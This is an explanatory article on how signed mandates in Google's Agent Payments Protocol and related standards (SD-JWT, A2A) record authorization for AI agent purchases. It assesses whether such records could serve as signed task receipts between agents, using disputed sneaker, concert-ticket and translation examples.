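# Signed mandates in agent payment protocols as a model for task receipts

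## Signed records of authorization and what a task receipt must prove

AI agents are programs, most of them built on large language models, that carry out multi-step tasks for a person or company. When an agent buys something, no customer clicks "pay", which online card payments have long treated as the sign that the customer agreed. Since 2025, Google and the large card networks have published protocols that replace the click with a signed record. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), that record is a mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may do on someone's behalf. Agents also give each other work that is not a purchase, such as translation, research or programming. A task receipt would be a signed record of what one agent asked of another, what the other accepted and delivered, and the first agent's final approval. Whether payment records are a good model for task receipts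 depends on what they can prove in a dispute.

### Two disputed tasks

The sample transaction in Google's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, at $199 with 30-day returns. Suppose a user asks her shopping agent to find sneakers, and it buys this pair unattended. When the charge appears on her statement, she tells her bank that she wanted the plain white version and would never have paid $199. To keep the money, the merchant needs proof that she authorized the agent to buy this pair at this price, while she needs proof of the limits she set in case the agent exceeded them. The bank has to decide between them without having seen her conversation with the agent or the agent's exchange with the merchant.

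The protocol's first home page, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, lists three questions: whether the user gave the agent authority for the particular purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if the transaction was wrong. It names the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer as parties that might be accountable. The current documentation adds the payment service provider and the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the agents.

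Some tasks do not centre on a purchase. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent might send a 40-page safety manual to a translation company's agent and ask for a German version by Friday. The German text comes back on time, the manufacturer's agent replies that it looks fine, and the manual goes to print. A month later, a customer notices that an electrical warning is missing. The manufacturer blames the translation company, which answers that the file it received had 39 pages, that nobody asked it to check the file for completeness, and that the manufacturer approved the result anyway. The manufacturer's lawyer doubts that a purchasing agent had the authority to approve safety text. The companies have no card network's rules to settle the dispute, and each keeps its logs on its own servers, where its staff could have edited them.

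### From a hash to a credential bound to a key

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the digest of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. If both companies had recorded the manual's digest on the day of the order, anyone who still had the file could recompute it and settle the dispute over the missing page, but the digest alone would not show who had recorded it.

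A digital signature identifies the signer, or at least the key used to sign. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software uses the private key and the record to compute a value that only a holder of the private key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. If the translation company signs "German version by Friday" and someone later changes Friday to Monday, the check fails.

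Most of the records in this field are signed JSON. JSON is a text format of names and values, such as `{"task": "translate", "into": "German", "pages": 40}`. The usual signed form is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which has three strings separated by dots: a header that names the signing method, then the content, then the signature. An ordinary JWT encodes its content but does not encrypt it, so anyone who holds the token can read all of it.

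That is awkward for a record that several parties handle. The translation company may want to show a subcontractor the deadline but hide the price. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, define a format for this called SD-JWT. Their example is a token with a person's address and birthdate, where the holder shows the address to one party and the birthdate to another. For each field that the holder may hide, the issuer generates a random string, the salt, and makes a list of the salt, field name and value. The issuer hashes each list and signs a record that contains only the digests. The holder receives the signed record with all the lists, and passes on the record with whichever lists he chooses. The recipient hashes those lists and checks that the digests appear in the signed record. Without the salt, a recipient could discover a hidden value by hashing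 every possible value and comparing the digests, if there were few enough to try. A century has only about 36,500 birthdates, which a laptop can hash in a moment.

The issuer decides which fields the holder may hide. The holder may send all, some or none of those fields, and the issuer can add decoy digests so that the recipient cannot tell how many are missing. This protects privacy but makes arbitration harder, because one side can produce a genuine signed record that omits a clause unfavorable to it. Terms that the parties are likely to dispute should probably be in fields the holder cannot hide.

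A verifiable credential is a record in which one party, the issuer, vouches for something about another and signs it. The holder keeps and presents the credential, and the verifier checks it before acting on it. For example, the manufacturer could issue its purchasing agent a credential to order translations for up to €2,000, which would serve as a letter of authority, and the translation company would be the verifier. A draft from the IETF, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards, adds an optional status provider that can tell the verifier if the issuer has withdrawn the credential. The verifier needs some check of this kind because the signature on a withdrawn credential remains valid.

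A copy of a digital credential works as well as the original, so a thief could use one. Key binding prevents this. The issuer writes the holder's public key into the credential (in a field named `cnf`, for "confirmation"), and the verifier demands a fresh signature from the matching private key. When the holder is an AI agent, that private key is the agent key. In the format that Fett and colleagues define, the signature covers a hash of the SD-JWT, a random value that prevents reuse of an old signature, and the name of the intended verifier. A dishonest translation company could not use the purchasing agent's credential to order goods elsewhere, because it lacks the private key and the signature it received from the agent names the company itself as the verifier. Key binding is optional in the standard, and anyone who obtains a credential without it can use that credential.

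### What a valid signature leaves open

Non-repudiation means that a signer cannot later credibly deny having signed. AP2's first home page makes a stronger claim, that the user's signature on the final shopping cart "provides non-repudiable proof of their intent". But a valid signature shows only that a person or program used a particular private key to sign particular bytes, and that those bytes have not changed since. Proving anything more, including the user's intent, requires other evidence.

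A valid signature doesn't prove who used the key, because thieves steal keys and careless owners copy them. The SD-JWT standard leaves open how the holder gets a key pair and allows the issuer to create it, in which case both have had the private key and either could have signed. AP2's current version also allows a user to have no signing key of her own. Instead, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after she approves. A court might well accept that as her consent, but the evidence would be the company's account of what she tapped, which the signature does not independently confirm.

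A signature also does not prove what the signer understood. Software could display one price and sign another. AP2 addresses this with the trusted surface, a screen run by deterministic code, without a language model, where the user reads and approves the mandate. This helps a good deal, though people approve things without reading them, and the signature does not prove what the screen displayed. According to the current documentation on disputes, which claims less than the old home page did, the records can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties "saw" once every check has passed. Even this assumes that the screen displayed the record accurately.

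A signed statement can still be false. If the translation company signs "all 40 pages translated" after translating 39, the signature still verifies. But the signature helps the manufacturer, because the company can no longer claim to have reported something else, and a signed false statement is strong evidence against its author. The signing time in a JWT can also be false, because the signer's software sets it. A countersignature from the other party or an outside timestamping service makes backdating harder.

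### The Agent2Agent protocol and its missing signatures

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different companies exchange tasks, messages and results. Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version, 1.0, was released in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the project. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations supported it that April. An agent that offers a service publishes an Agent Card, a JSON document with its name, skills and address. Another agent reads the card and sends a Message. The service agent then opens a Task with an identifier and a status, and returns its output (for example, the German manual) as an Artifact.

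Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not require signatures on Tasks, Messages, Artifacts or Agent Cards. Of these, only the Agent Card has a signature field, and it is optional. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the signer first puts the card's JSON into a canonical form, with its fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, and then signs the result. Without the canonical form, two copies with the same content could give different digests. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to switch on both the signing and the checking. The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare, on the same foundation's website, is rightly more careful: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity". The client still has to decide whether to trust the organization behind the key with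 its work.

A2A agents can still identify each other. The specification builds on ordinary web security, with encrypted connections and logins by API key, access token or certificate, so the translation company's server can know who is calling. But the company can't easily prove the caller's identity to anyone else. A login leaves an entry in the server's own log, and an arbitrator has only the company's word that the entry is genuine. By contrast, a third party can check a signed message years later without trusting either side's servers.

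The Task object is weak evidence for other reasons too. The agent that does the work creates the task's identifier and reports its status. "Completed" means that the task has finished successfully, and no status shows that the other side has reviewed and approved the result. "Submitted" means that the task has been received and acknowledged, but the agent may still reject it later. The agent also chooses which messages to keep in the task's history, and the specification forbids treating messages as a reliable way to deliver critical information. In the translation dispute, "looks fine" would have been such a message. Another status marks a task as paused until someone supplies a credential or an approval, but as Ghumare points out, the status grants no authority by itself.

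A2A could carry signed task receipts through an extension, with no change to the core protocol, once somebody has defined what a receipt contains. Messages and Artifacts can carry extension data, and an agent can declare in its card that clients must support a given extension. AP2 is already available as an A2A extension.

### Five facts for a task receipt

The requester is the party that hands over a task, and the performer is the party that takes it on. A full task receipt could establish five facts, which can be used to assess the payment systems and proposals in the following sections.

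| | Fact | Signature that would support it | What it would settle in the translation dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the requester asked for | The requester's, on the instructions and the digests of any attached files | Whether the manual had 39 or 40 pages, and whether the order included a completeness check |
| 2 | That the requester had authority to ask | That of the person or company behind the requester, on a credential with the requester's key and limits | Whether a purchasing agent could commission safety text |
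| 3 | That the performer accepted | The performer's, on the digest of the request | Whether the translators took on those terms and that deadline |
| 4 | What the performer delivered | The performer's, on the digest of the output | Which German file the translators stand behind |
| 5 | That the requester approved it | The requester's, on the same digest | Whether "looks fine" referred to that file |

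A requester cannot prove its authority by itself, because signing "I have authority" proves only that it has a key. Whoever granted the authority must sign the grant. The grant must also address approval separately from ordering, since a company may let an agent commission a translation but still want an engineer to approve the text. The records must also be linked. If the acceptance does not contain the digest of the request, the performer can pair a genuine acceptance with a different request. The same applies to delivery and approval.

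A performer's signature is weak evidence for the fourth fact because it shows which file the performer claims to have sent, but not whether the file arrived. A signed acknowledgement from the requester would show that it did, but a requester who dislikes the result or the bill has good reason not to sign, and cryptography can't force it to. The parties would have to agree in advance what silence means, for example that a delivery counts as approved after ten days without an objection.

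The list also omits the quality of the work. Approval shows at most that the requester was satisfied, and may show only that it was careless. For a purchase, software can compare an item number and a price with the user's limits and get a definite answer. It can't use such a comparison to check whether a translation is "a complete and accurate German version" or whether a contract review, the task that a later section writes out as a mandate, is competent. The sneakers are easier to specify, but the fourth fact is still unproven for them because a signature at checkout can't show what was in the box.

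## The first Agent Payments Protocol: intent, cart and payment mandates

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Etsy and Alibaba (Axios, *Google's new plan to build trust in AI agents as personal shoppers*, 2025). Visa was not on the first list (Constellation Research, *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*). Listed partners did not necessarily have a working service. Mehrotra (2025) announced PayPal's support the same day in *Agent Payments Protocol*, but wrote mostly about how PayPal could use the protocol in future.

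The launch post presented AP2 as a response to the three questions already described, which Google labels authorization, authenticity and accountability. The version 0.1 specification, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, adds the problem of agents that misread a request or invent product details. To address these problems, Google had the parties sign what they agreed, so that nobody had to rely on interpreting a language model's output. The first version achieved this for purchases that the user approved on the spot, but did much less for purchases made while the user was absent.

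### What the three mandates contained

The Intent Mandate recorded what the user wanted, and the Cart Mandate recorded the exact order. The Payment Mandate showed the card network and the issuer (the bank that provided the card) that an agent had taken part. Google described the mandates' contents in prose and published sample code, some of it in AP2's guide to running the protocol as an A2A extension. The prose and the code differ in ways that matter when the mandates are used as evidence.

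| Mandate | Contents according to the prose | Contents of the sample code | Signature in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Payer and payee, permitted payment methods, risk data, product criteria, prompt playback, expiry time | Free-text description, permitted merchants, product codes, refundability, whether the user must confirm the cart, expiry time | None |
| Cart | Payer and payee, chosen payment method, risk data, exact items, destination, price, any refund conditions | Cart and order numbers, items and prices, accepted payment types, total | The merchant's |
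| Payment | Whether an agent took part and whether the user was present | Order number, total, refund period, card token, name of the merchant's agent | The user's |

"Prompt playback" is the agent's restatement of the user's request in ordinary language. The user approves it, which gives her a chance to catch a misunderstanding before the agent spends anything. Her signature therefore covers the agent's wording, which may leave out something she said. The description in Google's sample is "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The mandate doesn't give the size, so a merchant would have to learn it some other way, and an arbitrator could not tell from the mandate whether the right size had arrived.

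The expiry time limits how long an agent can act on the mandate. Without one, a request for summer shoes could authorize a purchase in December, after the user had bought a pair elsewhere. Google also warned that an agent may obtain a payment token well before the purchase, which gives a thief time to misuse it.

Another field in the Intent Mandate shows whether the user must confirm the final cart. According to code comments in Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a third-party version of the mandate formats in the Rust programming language, the agent may buy without asking again if the value is "false", but the value must be "true" if the user has not signed the mandate. Google's sample has "false" but no field for a signature. A developer would have had to attach the signature somewhere else, and a merchant with only the sample could not tell whether any user had approved it.

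Even a limit with its own field could be lost. Google's guide calls the refund condition `required_refundability`, but its Python code, according to a comment in the Rust version, uses `requires_refundability`. The Rust version silently ignores the guide's spelling. If a mandate used that spelling to require refundable goods, a merchant running the Rust code would see no such condition.

The specification also requires the parties to share whether an agent took part and whether the user was present, but the sample Payment Mandate has no field labelled for either.

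### A purchase with the user present

Suppose a user asks her shopping agent for red shoes and keeps her phone at hand. The agent repeats the request and she confirms it. Her agent then collects anything that could change the price, such as the delivery address, because the merchant's agent must not issue a Cart Mandate until it has that information. Her agent sends the Intent Mandate to the merchant's agent, which creates a cart with one pair of shoes at $120.

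The merchant then signs the cart, which commits it to supply these shoes at this price. Google specified that the merchant's own system, not its agent, must sign. This is a sensible precaution against an agent inventing a price, provided the system checks the cart against the merchant's catalogue before signing.

A credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's cards. She chooses a card, and the wallet gives the shopping agent a token that stands in for the card number. The agent puts the token and the total into a Payment Mandate and sends her to a trusted screen on her own device, which receives both the cart and the Payment Mandate. She checks them and approves, typically with a fingerprint or something similar, and the device produces a signed attestation that she did so. The specification calls her check the "load bearing step".

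The agent sends the Payment Mandate and the attestation to the merchant's side, where the payment processor uses the mandate to request the payment credentials from the wallet. The processor passes the transaction to the network and the issuer and tells them that an agent was involved. The issuer can approve the payment, decline it or demand a further check, such as a one-time passcode. Mehrotra expected issuers with this information to reject fewer legitimate purchases and interrupt customers less often. AP2's *Life of a Transaction* describes the same sequence and allows any party, including the merchant, to demand a further check.

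A task receipt could use the same order of signatures. The merchant commits to exact terms before the user approves them, so the user never authorizes an order that the merchant could still change. A translation company could sign an offer to translate a 40-page file, identified by its digest, by Friday for €1,600, and the manufacturer could then approve that offer. This would establish what the manufacturer asked for and what the company accepted. But AP2's sequence ends with a payment receipt, which does not prove delivery.

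### Two concert tickets and a $1,000 budget

The specification's main example of a purchase in the user's absence is an order for two tickets to a July concert in Las Vegas. The user names the merchant, sets a budget of $1,000 and asks for seats "as close to the main stage as possible". Her agent is to buy as soon as the tickets become available. In the version 0.1 format, her Intent Mandate might look like this:

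```json
{
  "user_cart_confirmation_required": false,
  "natural_language_description": "Two tickets for the July show in Las Vegas, as soon as they are available. Budget $1,000. As close to the main stage as possible.",
  "merchants": ["Example Tickets"],
  "skus": null,
  "required_refundability": false,
  "intent_expiry": "2026-07-01T00:00:00Z"
}
```

The user signs the mandate, and her agent sends it to the merchant when the sale opens. In Google's example, the merchant finds three kinds of seats that meet the request and can't tell which she would prefer. It may then refuse to go ahead until she has seen all three. The agent calls her back, she chooses one, and she signs a Cart Mandate for those seats. The purchase then has the same evidence as one made with the user present, because she has approved the exact seats and price.

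The merchant may also decide not to call her back. Google allowed it to supply the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria. Suppose the choices are the fourth row at the far side for $480 a seat, the ninth row in the centre for $450, and the balcony for $300. Every pair costs less than $1,000, and the balcony is the cheapest at $600. The user would object that she asked to be as close as possible and had $400 left. The merchant could reply that she stated only a preference and that the tickets were within her budget. Her signature can't settle this, because they disagree only about the meaning of what she signed.

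Software can check little of this mandate beyond whether the merchant is on the list and whether the mandate has expired. The field for product codes (`skus`) is empty because she could not know the seat numbers in advance, and an empty field permits any product. The format has no field for a maximum price or a quantity, so an ordinary program can't enforce either. Google Cloud, which also used a ticket purchase to explain AP2, asked how a user could be sure that her agent wouldn't buy 200 tickets. This Intent Mandate guards against that only with a written sentence, which someone has to read.

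The merchant's staff or an arbitrator could understand "two tickets" or "$1,000" in the sentence, so it still has value as evidence after a bad purchase. But a merchant that wanted to check the budget automatically would need another language model to interpret a sentence that the first one wrote, and Google had argued that trust in an agent can't rest on interpreting a language model's ambiguous output. The specification's table of dispute scenarios is based on the assumption that comparing the Intent Mandate with the cart would reveal a purchase over budget. A human reader could probably spot one this way, but too late to stop the payment.

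The budget and the number of tickets are easy to repair, because a later version of the format could add a field for each. "As close as possible" is harder. Even if the parties agreed to measure distance in metres, a program would need a list of the seats that were free at the moment of purchase, which only the merchant has. The merchant could sign a list of the available seats and their prices, which would at least prevent it from changing its account later. Many tasks other than purchases have instructions of this kind. A request to "find the best supplier", for example, depends on which suppliers the performer looked at.

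Free text has another drawback for the user, because the merchant receives the whole mandate and learns the most she is willing to pay. A ticket seller who knows she has $1,000 has a reason to offer her seats for $990. Google presented this as an advantage in a different example, where a user wants a jacket in a green that isn't available and will pay up to 20% more for it. The merchant sees the offer, perhaps makes an exception to its production plans, and proposes a higher price. That may suit someone who badly wants a green jacket, but most buyers would rather not reveal their limit.

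The merchant also decides whether the mandate is clear enough, although it profits from the sale. Google expected merchants to weigh the sales they would lose by asking users to come back against the returns and complaints from not doing so. The risk of returns and complaints gives a ticket seller some reason to be careful, but less if it has a strict no-refund policy. The user in the example had not asked for refundable tickets.

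### Who signed the cart

According to the text of the specification and AP2's *Core Concepts*, the merchant generates the Cart Mandate and the user signs it with a key on her device. In the sample code, however, the merchant signs the cart, and a field for whether the user must sign is set to "false". The user's authorization is in the Payment Mandate.

Other descriptions also disagreed about who signs the Cart Mandate. In Mehrotra's account, the merchant signs the cart to guarantee the order and the user signs it to approve. Google described the Cart Mandate as "signed by merchant" in a developer workshop, while Chiao wrote in a blog post on the protocol that the agent signs it. An official page from early 2026 comparing AP2 with a related shopping protocol describes the Cart Mandate as the merchant's offer and puts the user's consent in separate signed records.

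Which records the user signs affects what a merchant can prove. Google's sample Payment Mandate contains a $120 total and an order number, but nothing about shoes. If the user signed only that record, she could admit to paying $120 and deny that it was for these shoes. The merchant could produce a signed cart with the same order number, but the merchant could have signed that cart after she complained.

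The user doesn't sign the cart itself, but according to the comments in the Rust version on Docs.rs, her authorization binds her to the hashes of both the cart and the Payment Mandate. An arbitrator would hash the merchant's copy of the cart and look for the digest in the record she signed. A match would show that she had authorized that cart and no other. The authorization in Google's sample is a shortened placeholder, so the sample doesn't confirm what her signature covers.

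This reading reconciles the prose with the code, but the merchant has to keep the cart as well as the user's authorization. An arbitrator could not determine from the digest alone what the user bought. A task receipt that identified the approved translation only by its digest would have the same weakness, so both companies would need to keep the German file for as long as a dispute was possible.

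### What Google left for later versions

If the merchant supplies both the mandate and the public key for checking it, an arbitrator needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the user. The specification suggests that an organization such as the card issuer could vouch for the key on the user's device. But it leaves open who should issue trusted keys, and lists issuers, payment networks, governments, merchants and third parties as candidates. Card issuers seem well placed to vouch for shoppers' keys because they have already checked the shoppers' identities. A manufacturer and a translation company may have no organization in common that could vouch for their keys.

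Agents had to identify themselves too. For the near term, Google proposed that each company compile a list by hand. A wallet provider could list the shopping agents it accepted, a shopping agent's developer could list the wallets it worked with, and merchants could keep their own lists. Google argued that this was less work than building a separate connection for every pair of companies. The lists would probably work well enough for a few large wallets and shopping agents, but the developer of a new agent would have to persuade each company to add it. Google expected later versions to rely more on established web security, such as proof that an agent's operator controls a domain name.

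The roadmap limited version 0.1 to "pull" payments, in which the merchant's side collects the money, as with cards. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that AP2 also supported stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to assets such as the dollar, but the roadmap left full support for "push" payments, which the payer sends, to versions 1.x. Subscriptions were also planned for versions 1.x. The longer-term plan included multi-merchant orders and real-time negotiation between buying and selling agents.

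For versions 1.x, Google also planned to support purchases made in the user's absence. It had described how the concert-ticket order should work, but its detailed sequence of messages covered only purchases with the user present. Version 0.1 therefore did not fully support the unattended sneaker purchase from the previous section. Google returned to such purchases in 2026 with separate open and closed mandates.

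## The 2026 version of the protocol: open and closed mandates, with receipts

On 28 April 2026, Google released version 0.2 of AP2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents purchases made while the user is absent as the important addition, and gives limited-run tickets as the example.

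The FIDO Alliance (2026) assigned AP2 to its Payments Technical Working Group, which will review and develop it along with Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard. The group's chairs come from Mastercard and Visa, so Visa can now influence AP2's development, although it was not on Google's first list of partners. The format may well change. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports from a FIDO conference later that year that the industry still had to work out what evidence to require of agents, and when. AP2's documentation still described version 0.2 in late August 2026, and nobody appears to have announced a later version since.

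### Two types of mandate, each open or closed

The Checkout Mandate covers what the user buys, and her agent shows it to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how she pays and goes to the credentials provider (such as her digital wallet), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a future purchase and names the agent key that may use it. A closed mandate covers one final transaction.

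A user who is present needs only closed mandates. She sees the final cart on the trusted surface and approves it, much as in version 0.1. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she approves two open mandates before she leaves. The agent later signs two closed mandates with its own key and presents each with the open mandate that authorizes it.

An open mandate never changes. The agent signs a second record, the closed mandate, which contains the hash of the first. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, summarizes this as a mandate that starts open and then becomes closed, but both records remain as evidence. An arbitrator can compare the limits in the open mandate with the agent's action recorded in the closed one.

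Version 0.2 also clarifies that the merchant signs the cart, as a JWT. The closed Checkout Mandate contains that JWT and its hash, and the user or her agent then signs the mandate. An arbitrator who has the full Checkout Mandate therefore has the cart with signatures from both sides, and the merchant no longer has to keep the cart separately.

The new format has no field for a free-text description of the request. It has constraints instead, which are limits that software can test. This clearly helps the merchant's software. The agent must still repeat the request to the user and get her approval, but the mandates no longer record how the agent described what she wanted, which leaves an arbitrator with less information.

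### The gold sneakers, with numbers

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* prints all four mandates for the $199 gold sneakers from the first section.

| Mandate | Signer | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | The agent's provider, on the user's behalf | One pair of the gold sneakers, from one permitted merchant |
| Open Payment | The agent's provider, on the user's behalf | At most 20000 cents, to the same merchant |
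| Closed Checkout | The agent | The merchant's signed cart and the cart's hash |
| Closed Payment | The agent | 19900 cents from a card ending in 4242, and the cart's hash |

With its long values shortened, the open Payment Mandate looks like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "min": 0, "max": 20000},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": [{"...": "oEH7i1gy"}]},
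    {"type": "payment.reference", "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLoxbbt"}
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "the agent's public key"},
  "iat": 1777342357,
  "exp": 1777345957
}
```

The last two fields give the creation and expiry times, in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 3,600 seconds apart, so the agent had an hour, from 02:12:37 to 03:12:37 UTC on 28 April 2026. The agent signed the closed Payment Mandate after 13 seconds and the closed Checkout Mandate six seconds later. This order follows the protocol, in which the agent gets a payment token from the credentials provider before going to the merchant. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task. An hour is long enough to buy sneakers already on sale, but a user who wants tickets that go on sale next month has to sign a mandate that lasts for weeks.

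Each closed mandate has an `sd_hash` field that contains the hash of the open mandate behind it. This hash begins with FzLoxbbt in the closed Checkout Mandate and uixoHemm in the closed Payment Mandate. If somebody later produced an open Payment Mandate with a limit of $300, its hash would be different and the closed mandate would not match it.

Another hash, of the merchant's signed cart, links the payment to the cart. It begins with NivWhuqf and appears as `checkout_hash` in the closed Checkout Mandate and as `transaction_id` in the closed Payment Mandate. The user's bank can therefore tie the $199 to one cart without seeing its contents. To stop the bank from guessing the contents, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to use a signature method with a random component, which does the same job as the salt in an SD-JWT.

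The open Payment Mandate links to the open Checkout Mandate by including its hash, FzLoxbbt, under `conditional_transaction_id`. The agent can therefore spend the $200 only on a checkout within the shopping limits set by that Checkout Mandate.

The documentation prints the merchant's cart twice, once in readable form and once inside the encoded token that the merchant signed, and the two don't match. The readable cart has a price of 199.0 and a 30-day return policy. The decoded token has a price of 19900 and links to the merchant's privacy policy and terms of service, but no return policy. Google's editors probably wrote the readable version by hand. But in a real dispute over a return, the user could prove only that the merchant had signed a link, and the merchant could have changed the linked page since then. If the return policy matters, the signed cart should include the policy's text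 or a hash of it.

### How a verifier tests the constraints

The merchant tests the constraints on the checkout. The credentials provider tests those on the payment, and so does the network if it takes part. They must all use deterministic code for these tests, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation. AP2 requires this because it treats any agent in the transaction as a potential attacker.

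This division of work also protects the user's privacy, because the price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the merchant doesn't need to see. In version 0.1, the ticket seller could read the user's $1,000 budget. The protection is weaker if the merchant processes its own payments, which AP2 allows, because the payment processor may receive the open Payment Mandate.

A verifier first checks the signatures on both mandates and the hash that links them. For this step, AP2 relies on Oliver's "Delegate SD-JWT", a single-author draft that is not yet a finished standard. The verifier then checks that the agent kept any value the open mandate had fixed, and finally tests the constraints one at a time.

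Under the allowed-merchants constraint, the user approves a list of merchants, and the agent may hide any entry on it. If she approved five shoe shops, the agent can show each shop only its own entry. Hiding an entry is safe because it only shortens the list of permitted merchants. The constraint fails if the agent reveals no entries, or if the merchant is not among those revealed. A corresponding constraint in the Payment Mandate restricts who can receive the money. The documentation doesn't specify which merchant details have to match, and its example omits the merchant identifier that the format requires.

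**Line items.** The user lists what she wants, how many of each, and which products are acceptable. In the documentation's example, she wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. Software has to match every item in the cart to something she asked for, with nothing left over in the cart or on her list.

The documentation suggests solving this as a maximum-flow problem, which means finding the most that can flow through a network of pipes, given each pipe's capacity. A source connects to each of her requirements through a pipe whose capacity is the quantity she wants. Each product in the cart connects to a drain through a pipe whose capacity is the quantity in the cart. Pipes of unlimited capacity run from each requirement to the products that would satisfy it. The cart passes if the maximum flow equals both the total she asked for and the total in the cart.

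| Cart | Items required | Items in cart | Maximum flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| Red shoes, blue shoes | 2 | 2 | 1 | Fail |
| Red shoes | 2 | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| Red shoes, blue shoes, socks | 2 | 3 | 2 | Fail |

The cart with red shoes and blue shoes has the right totals, but the shoe requirement allows only one pair. The cart with three items has everything she asked for but fails because of the extra pair. An agent therefore can't add extra products to an otherwise correct order.

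A simpler program could handle this example, but it might fail when the requirements overlap. Suppose the user wants one pair in red or blue and another that must be red, and the cart contains one of each colour. A program that assigns the red pair to the first requirement has nothing left for the second and wrongly rejects the cart. The maximum flow is still two, because the blue pair can meet the first requirement and the red pair the second.

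Line items suit sneakers better than concert seats, because the user has to list product identifiers and may not know them before the seats go on sale. If the seller publishes a code for each block of seats in advance, she can accept the front blocks and leave out the balcony. She can also set the quantity at two, which version 0.1 had no field for. But she still can't ask for the best seats left in a block. She could leave out the line items, since constraints are optional, but then an allowed merchant could sell her agent anything within the price limit.

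**Amount range.** The payment must fall between a minimum and a maximum, in the same currency. The sneakers pass because they cost 19900 cents, one dollar below the maximum.

**Recurrence and budget.** A user can let an agent reuse a Payment Mandate, for example once a month and at most 12 times, and cap the total spent. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and each payment is $90. The first 11 payments come to $990. The 12th would bring the total to $1,080, so the verifier must reject it even though the user allowed up to 12 payments.

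To check these two constraints, a verifier has to keep a running total, because the mandates for one payment don't show how many others came before. If two verifiers kept separate totals, an agent might spend the budget twice. The documentation also requires monthly payments to be "sufficiently separated in time" without defining a month, so payments on 31 January and 28 February might pass with one verifier and fail with another.

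The remaining payment constraints limit which card or account the agent may use, when the payment may take place, and which company may start a bank transfer.

Anyone can add a new type of constraint by publishing a unique name for it, a format and a procedure for testing it. A verifier that doesn't recognize a constraint must treat it as failed. If a user's mandate requires shoes made without leather and the shop's software doesn't recognize that constraint, the shop can't go ahead with the sale. It returns the error `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent can then ask the user to approve the exact cart. Merchants will lose some sales, but it's the right rule, because in version 0.1 a misspelled refund condition could disappear without warning.

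The rule doesn't fully prevent that kind of mistake, because it covers unknown constraints but the documentation doesn't say what to do about an unknown field within a known constraint. For example, the optional `max_occurrences` field limits the number of payments. A developer who misspells it as `max_occurences` could produce a valid constraint that seems to allow any number of payments. Verifiers should reject unknown fields as well.

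### A limit of 100.50

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the maximum in an amount range to be a whole number of cents, but the example just below that rule has a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number.

Suppose a developer copies the example to set a limit of $100.50. A strict verifier rejects the mandate because 100.50 isn't a whole number. A less strict one reads it as cents and blocks any payment over $1. If the verifier's developer also learned from the example, it reads the amount as dollars and applies the limit the user wanted. The first two verifiers block legitimate payments, but they don't let the agent overspend. The agent could overspend if a verifier that treats amounts as dollars received the sneaker mandate, because it would read 20000 as $20,000, a hundred times what the user approved.

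The signature is valid under all of these readings because it covers a number with no unit. The user may have approved "$200" on the trusted surface, but the sneaker mandates don't record what the screen displayed. An arbitrator would probably follow the written rule and treat the example as a slip, especially since the sneaker mandates use cents.

The budget constraint is harder to interpret because the documentation defines it only as a "number", with no unit, and uses 1000.00 as its example. Closed Payment Mandates record their amounts in cents. A program that added up those amounts and compared the sum with 1000 would stop the spending at $10. One fix would be to put the unit in the field's name, for instance `max_cents`, so that the signature covers it.

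The documentation has a similar inconsistency in the names of the mandates. One passage requires the type `mandate.payment` and another requires `mandate.payment.1`, but verifiers must check for an exact match. A developer who followed the first passage would create mandates that a correct verifier rejects. Some of this is understandable in version 0.2, but a task receipt will include many kinds of terms besides price, and the parties' software could interpret each one differently.

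### Two ways to sign for the user

In the sneaker example, the company behind the user's agent signs her open mandates with its own key, labelled `agent-provider-key-1`, and she signs nothing herself. AP2 calls this the Trusted Agent Provider model. The provider also runs the trusted surface on which she approves the mandates, and must ensure that the agent can't reach the signing key or use it without that surface.

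In the User Credential model, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the user a credential tied to a key in her wallet. The wallet shows her the mandate and signs it with that key after she approves. The merchant has to trust that the issuer has made sure the wallet asks for consent properly. The user can authorize many agents with one credential, and merchants don't have to vet the company behind each agent, as they do in the provider model.

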